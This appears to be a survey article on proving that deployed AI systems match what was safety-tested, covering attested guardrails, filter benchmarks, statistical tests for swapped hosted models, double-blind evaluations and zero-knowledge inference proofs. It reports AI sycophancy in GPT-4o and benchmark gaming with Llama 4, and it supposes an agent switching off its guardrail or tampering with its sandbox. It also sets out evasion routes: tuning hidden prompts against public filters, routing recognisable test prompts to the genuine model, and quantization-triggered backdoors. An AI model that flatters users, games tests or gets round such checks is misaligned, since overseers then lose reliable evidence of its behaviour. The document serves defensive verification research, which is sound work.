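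*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that let AI agents trade with one another, explains that proof of execution shows a task meets its requirements only if the proof covers the agreed condition for accepting the work. The invoice company's payment rule can satisfy this. If its code is correct, proof that the rule ran and allowed the payment also proves that the account was on the list. Proof that the email classifier ran shows only that it gave the email a particular score.

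*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) measured both kinds of check in a newer system, designed to let regulators test agents. A monitor inside a TEE compares each action with a plan made before the agent reads any outside text. Its fixed rules blocked every forbidden action that reached them and no permitted ones. A language model judged whether the agent's disclosures complied with privacy law. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of the violations, depending on which model acted as the agent, and 4% to 10% of the lawful disclosures. Duddu and colleagues state that they measured the judge's accuracy but did not prove it.

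Six of the seven people who wrote the proof-of-guardrail paper work at Sahara AI. The company announced the system with the claim that "AI safety needs proof, not promises" (Sahara AI). Customers could easily take this to mean that a verified agent is safe, a reading the paper warns against.

### Whether a better filter would solve the problem

Llama Guard 3-8B dates from 2024, and newer filters do better. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on ToxicChat using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. Llama Guard scored 54, close to the 56 that Jin and colleagues found, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 83 with half as many weights.

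Such scores depend heavily on how the testers set up the comparison. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) also used ToxicChat in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, but reported scores of 30 for Llama Guard and 58 for the same version of Qwen3Guard. The filter's settings also affect its score. Qwen3Guard can label a message controversial, and in Liu and colleagues' test its score fell from 83 to 69 when they counted those messages as unsafe. The wrapper's measurement should therefore cover the filter's settings. Otherwise, a company could prove that it ran a good filter even if it had configured it badly.

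A high score can also hide a serious fault. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) trained a filter to check a chatbot's replies as they are written, and found that the filter was mostly judging the user's question. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it labelled both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. After further training on examples designed to correct this, its average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

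Filters may do worse still against attacks their developers have not seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters, and all did worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public collections, some of which may have been in the filters' training data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used mathematical verification instead of test prompts and found "safety holes" in every classifier it examined. These are regions of a classifier's internal representation that it accepts but should treat as harmful. Some may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the result does not show how easily an attacker could use them.

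### Getting past a guardrail that really runs

All these error rates come from fixed test sets, but the company that runs the agent can download the public filter, try out versions of its private prompt against it, and deploy one whose harmful replies get through. Nobody outside the company would see the failed attempts. Jin and colleagues give the invented example of a financial adviser whose secret prompt tells it to promote its owner's shares. After this kind of tuning, the adviser could send misleading advice with a valid proof attached.

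A better filter makes tuning harder, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose each rewording of a harmful reply had an independent 46% chance of passing. Five attempts would then give the company a 95% chance of finding one that passes. If the filter caught 95% of such replies, the company would need 59 attempts for the same chance, which a computer could make in minutes. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but the company can also learn from each failure. Oblakov and colleagues released their filter's weights and say they did not test it against attackers who adapt to those weights.

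An auditor could look for a harmful prompt directly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an attested audit like Imamura's, in which a language model inspects the private agent's code. This would probably catch a prompt that openly told the agent to promote shares, but the company could tune its prompt to get past the auditor too.

The agent might also attack the wrapper. OpenClaw can execute commands, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent switch off the guardrail after the hardware has measured the code. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text, such as a system prompt, that cannot run as a program. This is sensible, but the invoice company's private harness is itself a program. Even inside the wrapper, the harness could skip the guardrail by contacting the bank without asking a language model for a tool call. The company would have to publish the harness,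 have it audited, or let it reach the bank only through the guardrail.

Duddu and colleagues' results show why the guardrail also needs restrictions enforced by the operating system. In 100 tests of forbidden system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection), their monitor alone stopped 74. The other 26 came from inside a tool that was already running, where the monitor could not detect them. Adding restrictions in the Linux kernel stopped all 100. However, the signed report cannot yet prove directly that those restrictions were in place.

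Another possibility is to measure the private agent as well. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a design that measures agents, models and tools before they can influence the system. The customer would then learn when the invoice company had replaced its agent, but not how the new one behaves.

The proof also leaves a gap when the wrapper calls outside models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on other companies' computers, outside the TEE. The proof covers the wrapper's code for calling them, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service. But the measurement doesn't include Llama Guard's weights, so the customer has to trust the outside service to run the right filter and report its result accurately.

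The company could close this gap by moving the filter into the TEE. Llama Guard's 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB at the usual precision, the entire memory of the server in the experiment. The filters from Lenin and colleagues and from Oblakov and colleagues each have fewer than a billion weights and would need 1 to 2 GB. The invoice agent's model has public weights, so it could run in a TEE too. Duddu and colleagues ran models of 8 to 14 billion weights this way, using a protected graphics processor, and their monitoring and signatures added less than 1% to the running time.

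### Who would maintain an approved guardrail

Jin and colleagues recommend that users require proof of a "best-practice" open-source guardrail and wrapper. They expect a community to decide what qualifies, using research, shared tests and deliberate attacks, because few users can judge a filter from its code. One careful review could then serve the customers of thousands of agents, and a company could no longer pick an obscure filter for its weakness. But a method of getting past the approved filter would work against every agent that used it.

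They do not say which organisation would do the work, and there would be a lot of it. Lenin and colleagues attack their filters every week and trace each successful attack to the part that should have stopped it. Someone would also have to fix security flaws in the wrapper, its Linux system and its libraries. Each update changes the measurement, so the maintainers would need to publish the new value and specify when customers' software should stop accepting the old one. The measurement in the paper's Telegram example already differs from the one on the project's website.

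A filter's developer is the obvious choice to retrain it, especially since outsiders often lack the data. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filters, lists in-house training data for many of them. But someone else should grade the filter. Oblakov and colleagues' filter came third out of 35 in their own comparison, and they report that it drops to fifth without the three groups of tests they wrote. A university group or a public institute could write new attack prompts for each round and keep them secret until the results were in. An open-source foundation could maintain the wrapper and the list of approved measurements. All of this needs steady funding. If the money came mainly from companies that sell agents, the testers might hesitate to withdraw approval from a filter those companies relied on.

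The invoice company's payment rule would need much less attention than its email classifier. Reviewers could check the rule thoroughly once and recheck it only when its code changed, but they would need to test the classifier again whenever fraudsters found a new way to write an email.

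## Detecting from outside that a hosted model has changed

The invoice company can prove that its guardrail ran because it put the guardrail in a TEE. Most companies that host AI models offer no such proof. Their customers know the model's name, its answers, and what the company tells them about the system. A customer who reads that a model passed a safety test in March must use this information to work out whether the model answering her in May is the same one.

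### When a name keeps leading to the same system

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a model's name referentially stable for a safety claim if the name leads to the same configuration on all the dates, in all the places and for all the users that the claim covers. The configuration includes every part of the system that could materially affect the tested behaviour. Formally, if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that someone reaches by using the name *i* in circumstances *c*, then *r*(*i*; *c*) must be the same for every *c* that the claim covers.

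A hosted model's name behaves like a branch name in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A branch name such as "main" moves to the newest version whenever somebody adds work to the branch. But people cite model names in safety reports as though they were commit hashes. Git computes a commit hash from the contents of a version, so the hash cannot lead to different code. Git also has tags, which mark releases and by custom stay where they are, although their owners can move them.

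A claim that a hosted model is safe depends both on evaluators having tested a configuration and found it safe, and on people who use the model's name now reaching that configuration. If the name now refers to a different configuration, the original finding may still be true, but nobody can rely on it. If a second laboratory repeats the test under the same name and gets a worse result, it cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong, its own test differed, or the provider changed the system.

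### OpenAI's fingerprints

Responses from one of OpenAI's programming interfaces include a `system_fingerprint`, a short code that serves as a more detailed label than the model's name. In its documentation, OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration behind the response, and it advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt repeatedly, in batches of 100, from one account and a stable internet address, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed. Only the time of the requests varied on their side, so they attribute the variation in the codes to OpenAI.

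| Model name | Share of responses with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

For every name, two responses picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than one time in five. This includes the four names that contain a date, even though researchers and auditors widely treat dated names as fixed versions. An auditor who recorded the fingerprint during a safety test and checked again later would usually find a different one, whether or not anything important had changed.

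The fingerprint can't be used to tie a test to a system. Ristea and Mavroudis compared fingerprints and not the models' answers, so their results don't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. A new one might mean that the company had replaced a safety filter, or that a request went to a different group of servers, which could change little more than how numbers are rounded.

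The fingerprints do carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name points to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name in the survey. But OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

### Four cases in which the name was not enough

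In April 2025, the name GPT-4o referred to several systems within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began rolling back to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

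In OpenAI's tests before the release, the new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a launch. A way to check whether the deployed model was the one they had tested would have shown outside researchers that their results were out of date, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake.

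Llama 4 Maverick, released the same month, had separate tested and published versions at the same time. In its launch announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", but the version people could download was different. LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having people choose between two answers, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the version on its leaderboard was a customised model, optimised for human preference (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

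Meta said the Llama 4 version on LMArena's leaderboard was one of many chat-optimised versions it experiments with, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. LMArena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the leaderboard version's answers as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

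LMArena then added the downloadable version of Maverick to its rankings. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place, but the post is weak evidence for the exact rank. LMArena could make this comparison without Meta's help because the weights were public.

Nobody outside xAI can say exactly what changed in Grok after reports emerged in late December 2025 that it could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. In January 2026, the social network X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That description was too general to show whether the company had changed the image model, its instructions or a filter.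 Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one replaced it. A regulator who tests Grok now is testing a later system and has no version name by which to identify the earlier one.

In the 2026 election test, the difference came from how the model was accessed. Gardner announced the analysis in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). It covered 151,872 answers from seven AI services to common voter questions and was commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that about 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) adds that 5.9% of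 the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. For Claude, about one answer in three was wrong or outdated.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) had described its work on election safeguards, which include directing people to accurate voting information. If some of these operate only in Anthropic's own app, the researchers were partly testing a system that most voters never use. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the web interface, which suggests that missing safeguards were not the main cause of the errors. If Anthropic's explanation is right, people who use other companies' products built on the developer interface may also reach Claude without the safeguards.

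### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider cannot rely on a hosted model's own account of what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but gave reliable details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt identifying them as Meta's LLaMA made most of them misreport even their family.

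Comparing individual answers works no better. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosting services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely next token. None of the services' answers exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. A verifier who has the weights and the full prompt can recompute answers and allow for rounding differences. Otherwise, she can collect many answers and compare them statistically.

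Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that works like this:

1. The verifier chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. She collects about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, which can be her own copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date.
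3. She collects the same number of answers from the service now, with the same settings.
4. She calculates the distance between the two sets.
5. She mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets, and calculates the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance gets by chance.
6. She concludes that the systems differ if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. If they are the same, she will get a false alarm about 5% of the time.

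To calculate the distance, she takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token:

D = S<sub>reference</sub> + S<sub>now</sub> − 2S<sub>between</sub>

Each S is the average number of positions at which two answers match. The first S is for two reference answers, the second for two current answers, and the third for one of each. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two current answers. If a reference answer and a current answer also match at 20, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 15, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10, and the systems probably differ.

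A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for one test but too high for regular monitoring. A verifier who tested an unchanged service every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. If she lowered the rate to 0.1%, she would get one roughly every three years but would need more answers from the service to detect a small change.

### How much these tests detect

With 250 answers from each side, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were quantized or that added a hidden statistical mark (a watermark) to their text. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with the test's Wikipedia prompts. The test always detected when one model replaced another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times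 in four.

Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and false alarms would account for only one or two of these. Some services' answers differed from those of Meta's weights more than a different model's would have. The test does not identify the cause, which could be deliberate cost-cutting, a watermark or a mistake in the serving software.

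*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier takes 100 prompts from real conversations and has her own copy of the model answer each one 100 times. At each step of an answer, her copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. She scores each answer, including the service's, by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score. For each prompt, she then finds where the service's score falls among the scores of her own 100 answers.

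If the service runs the same model, its answers will be spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 in the highest-scoring tenth. If 30 fall there, the service is choosing unlikely words too often, and the verifier has good reason to think something differs. A standard statistical test measures the unevenness and keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest provider might substitute only some of its answers, so they averaged each test's detection rate over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. Perfect detection would score close to 1, and a test that produced only random false alarms would score 0.05. Both tests in this comparison used 100 answers from the service.

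| What the provider changed | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden prompt to break safety rules, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The results for hidden prompts are the most encouraging for safety, because the prompts changed even ordinary conversations enough for both tests to detect them well. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. Gao and colleagues had reported detecting them well with more answers, but Cai and colleagues, using the same kind of test on smaller models, detected them less than 20% of the time. A verifier should therefore find out how well a test works on her particular model before treating a pass as evidence that the model hasn't changed.

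Quantization is also hard to detect by other methods. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell original models from 8-bit copies by their writing, using 10,000 answers from each version, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Quantization also barely changes scores on standard exams. Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and an 8-bit version got 77.8%. A change this small may not matter to most users, but an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only after quantization. If the misbehaviour also needs a rare trigger, ordinary answers would give little sign of it.

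The tests can also flag a harmless difference. In Zhu and colleagues' trial of live services, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face every time. The service was omitting a space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities are a much stronger signal than the text alone, although they also vary a little with the hardware and software. The verifier again needs her own copy of the model, and the provider has to supply the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic, supplied none.

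An outsider has no weights to use as a reference for a closed model, but she can still check a reseller against the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave different answers to mathematics and science questions than the official versions did. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of a reseller's requests goes to a substitute. The outsider can check the developer itself only against its own earlier answers. She can learn that the service has changed since she collected them, but not whether it was the evaluated system then.

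### A provider that recognises the test

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of its answers. If it sends a share *q* of requests to a cheaper model, the distance in Gao and colleagues' test becomes

D<sub>mixed</sub> = *q*<sup>2</sup> × D<sub>full</sub>

where D<sub>full</sub> is the distance if it substituted every answer. With one answer in five substituted, the distance falls to 4% of its full value. This helps explain why Cai and colleagues found that, at that level, the test did no better than chance at detecting an 8-bit model. The verifier can compensate with roughly 25 times as many answers, which would still cost less than $25 at the prices Gao and colleagues paid.

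Collecting more answers will not help if the provider can recognise the test. Gao and colleagues' procedure sends the same 25 or so prompts about ten times each, which few ordinary customers would do. The provider could look for repeated prompts, or for questions from well-known exams, and send those to the genuine model while everyone else gets the cheaper one. The verifier's two sets of answers would then match however many she collected, because they would all come from the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a variation in which the provider adjusts a new system until it gives the old system's answers to the prompts that verifiers are likely to use.

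The verifier's best defence is to look like an ordinary customer. Zhu and colleagues' test helps by using real users' prompts, each only once. Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest varying the accounts, internet addresses, locations and patterns of use. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works, which might pick out the prompts most likely to expose it and answer those honestly.

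The rank-based test needs one answer per prompt, so a business could apply it to answers it has already received in its normal work instead of sending test prompts. If the invoice company rented its agent's public model from a hosting service, it could pick 100 of last month's requests at random and compare the answers with those from its own copy of the model. The host would not have known which requests the company would check. The company would need the complete prompts, including any text that the host added.

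This works for a change that affects ordinary answers, but many safety filters act only on rare requests. If a filter affects one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such prompt, and one unusual answer would not trigger the alarm. An outsider comparing everyday answers would probably not have noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms, even if she had been able to use those platforms.

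To test a safety filter, an outside tester has to send requests that it should block. These are the easiest requests for a provider to recognise, and sending them may get the tester's account suspended. An attested evaluation removes the need to disguise test requests, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

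## Tying a safety evaluation to the deployed system

If a provider cooperates, an evaluator can test a model inside a TEE and publish a signed result that identifies the model by the hash of its weights. If the public service also runs in a TEE and reports the same hash, users can tell that the result applies to the model answering them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They assume that the company won't reveal its weights, the auditor won't reveal the test questions, and both have to use somebody else's computers.

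### From a signed test to a signed answer

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's questions and scoring code. The rest takes three steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large for the test machine, the company sends it in encrypted form to a TEE, which quantizes it. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. **Run the test.** The company and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It signs the overall result together with the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes them in a public log.
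3. **Answer users.** The company loads its model into another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement covering the model's hash, her prompt, the answer and the test result.

A user who receives a harmful answer can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the answer came from a model with that test result.

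The preparation step introduces a weakness. Schnabl and colleagues allow a company to test the quantized model and deploy the original, because one approximates the other. But a dishonest company could in principle exploit rounding to make the original misbehave while it still quantizes to the version that passed the test. Testing the exact file that the company deploys removes this risk.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat.

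| | Ordinary processor, in a TEE | Ordinary processor, no TEE | Graphics processor, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. They report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without a TEE. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes more than three and a half minutes. Most of the slowdown comes from the lack of a graphics processor, and they expect a version with a protected graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary serving.

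The ToxicChat results also show that a signed score may reveal little. The TEE version gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 (2.4%) and the graphics processor version gave 13 (2.6%), a difference too small to distinguish the two versions. The signature guarantees that somebody ran this test on this model, even if the test is weak.

A company that sells an agent would need to test more than the model's weights. Suppose a laboratory keeps 400 fraudulent invoices secret and runs them through the invoice company's entire agent, including its private harness and system prompt, inside a TEE. The laboratory publishes that the agent refused to pay 388 of them, along with a hash of each part of the agent. The wrapper that signs each payment could hash the private agent as it loads and include those hashes in the signed document, though the version by Jin and colleagues does not hash the agent. The customer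 could then see that the laboratory's result applied to her payment. If the company changed one line of its prompt, it would need a new test, or customers would see that the result no longer applied.

### The double-blind pilot

An evaluator who tests a private model over a network has to send it the questions, and the company might later train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and several partners tested a private model without this risk.

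Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AVERI as a think tank that wants to make audits of leading AI companies possible, but not exactly to be the auditor itself.

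The partners' technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. Both sides check the TEE's attestation, upload their encrypted material, and approve each other's code before it runs. Either side can black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. The TEE checks the hidden parts and signs a statement for the other side.

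The pilot showed that an evaluator can test a company's private model without revealing its questions to the company or seeing the model's weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. The pilot went further than a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used the old, public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the protected hardware, and report that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

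The secrecy of the questions depended on Google more than the design intends. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only functions from the approved list would have taken too much work, so some of Google's code ran without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders can read the source of the operating system that ran in the TEE but cannot rebuild the exact version, because each build requires private signing keys.

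Trask and colleagues say that a TEE protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. A company in that position could attempt the physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated on Intel's TEEs. Nothing suggests that Google tried to see the questions, but evaluators who distrusted the company would want another host.

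Neither the announcement nor the technical report links the tested model to the public Gemini service. They give no hash of the tested weights, no scores, and no way to compare the tested configuration with the one that answers users. The approved list can show that hidden code cannot leak the questions, but not that the public service uses the same weights, code and filters. Someone who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite therefore has to take Google's word that AVERI tested the same model.

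The model was also more than a year old. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a successor that was already available when the pilot was announced. The partners aimed to protect the questions and the weights, and they made no claim about the public service. To tie the evaluation to that service, the TEE could sign the hash of the weights along with the results, and Google could run the service in TEEs that report the same hash.

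Trask and colleagues speculate that this kind of set-up could also help test very capable models. If a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the TEE would stop. That may be too optimistic, because a model that exploited a flaw in software already in memory might leave the hash unchanged.

### Publishing a hash now and the model later

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way to link tests to services that would eventually make the tested model public:

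1. Each deployed version of a model carries a hash in its name, and the provider serves it deterministically so that others can later repeat its answers.
2. The provider runs its published safety tests in a TEE, which makes a permanent record of the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs.
3. The provider places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. One possible trigger is the point at which public models are already more capable in every area of risk that the provider tracks.

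Complete transcripts would reveal more than the single score from an attestable audit, because readers could check how the provider graded each answer and whether it left any out. But publishing them would also spoil the questions for future tests, so an evaluator might prefer to publish only a hash of the transcripts at first.

Until the release, a dishonest provider could keep the old hash in the model's name while running something else. A user who had saved her prompts and answers could expose this later by running the prompts through the released system. She would need the complete prompts, including any hidden instructions, and hardware that rounds numbers the same way. The threat of exposure might deter a large company with a reputation to protect. But exposure would do little for a customer who had lost money to a fraudulent invoice years earlier, and a model that stayed more dangerous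 than the public ones might never be released.

A single hash of the whole system could also change too often to be useful. One OpenAI model name returned 223 different fingerprints in two months, and users would soon ignore a hash that changed so often. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and each filter would show which part had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

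Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a stronger check before the release. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves for each answer that the committed model produced the text. A user doesn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever holds the machine.

These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one use of a model with 7 billion weights. The largest model with a reported proof by late 2026 was Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's system FlashProve handles Maverick and presents a rival system for smaller models.

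| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These speeds are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware and the systems prove different things. FlashProve processes text in stretches of 1,024 tokens, each taking about 9 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 (111 tokens per second). By default, its proof confirms only the token that follows the stretch. An optional mode checks every token of a saved reply but accepts some that were not the model's first choice. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models normally make, and a reply still passes if the provider has cut it short.

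Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices for graphics processors, takes up 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to verify.

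Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer and rounding differences could produce several. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of the Qwen model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On MMLU it scored 81.8%, against 83.2% for the original.

A company that answers users with the original model cannot honestly use Sable to prove those answers. It would have to serve the whole-number version, and evaluators would have to test that version too. Serving it is practical, since Solberg's software ran about as fast as a common 8-bit version with one user and 79% as fast with 32.

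Proving time is the other obstacle. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics processor at roughly 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. That is too slow for proving every answer from a popular service, but probably not for proving a safety test. At 111 tokens per second, a company could process 500 test exchanges of 1,024 tokens each in about 77 minutes on one chip. Even if checking every token took several times longer, the company would only have to do it once per release.

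Providers can reduce the resources needed by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one such run on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Song's system also uses sampling, and it checks the server's actual calculation instead of a whole-number version. However, at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times the resources.

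This tolerance is reasonable for a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but much less reasonable for safety, where one altered sentence can cause harm. Song's commitment covers hidden system prompts, which many other methods leave out. The first version does not cover separate classifiers, so it could not show that a safety filter had run.

### What can stay private, and what has to be public

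The four approaches differ in how they connect a test to the system that answers users.

| Approach | What connects the test to the service | What stays secret | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable audit | The service's TEE reports the tested hash with each answer | Weights and test questions | The chip maker and whoever holds the machines |
| Double-blind pilot | Nothing that the partners have published | Weights and test questions | Google, as model owner, cloud provider and checker of the attestation |
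| Tang's proposal | A hash in the model's name, which outsiders can check after the release | Weights, until the release | The provider's honesty in the meantime |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Each proof refers to the committed model | Weights | A proof system that covers the model as served |

If a customer only wants to know whether the tested system is the one answering her, the company does not have to publish its weights, prompts or source code. A hash or commitment is enough, as long as she trusts whoever designed and ran the test. Several other things do have to be public:

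- the hash or commitment for each part of the tested system
- the software that runs the test and issues the certificates, in a form that outsiders can rebuild
- a description of what the test measures, how it scores answers, and what result counts as a pass
- the results of every run, including the bad ones

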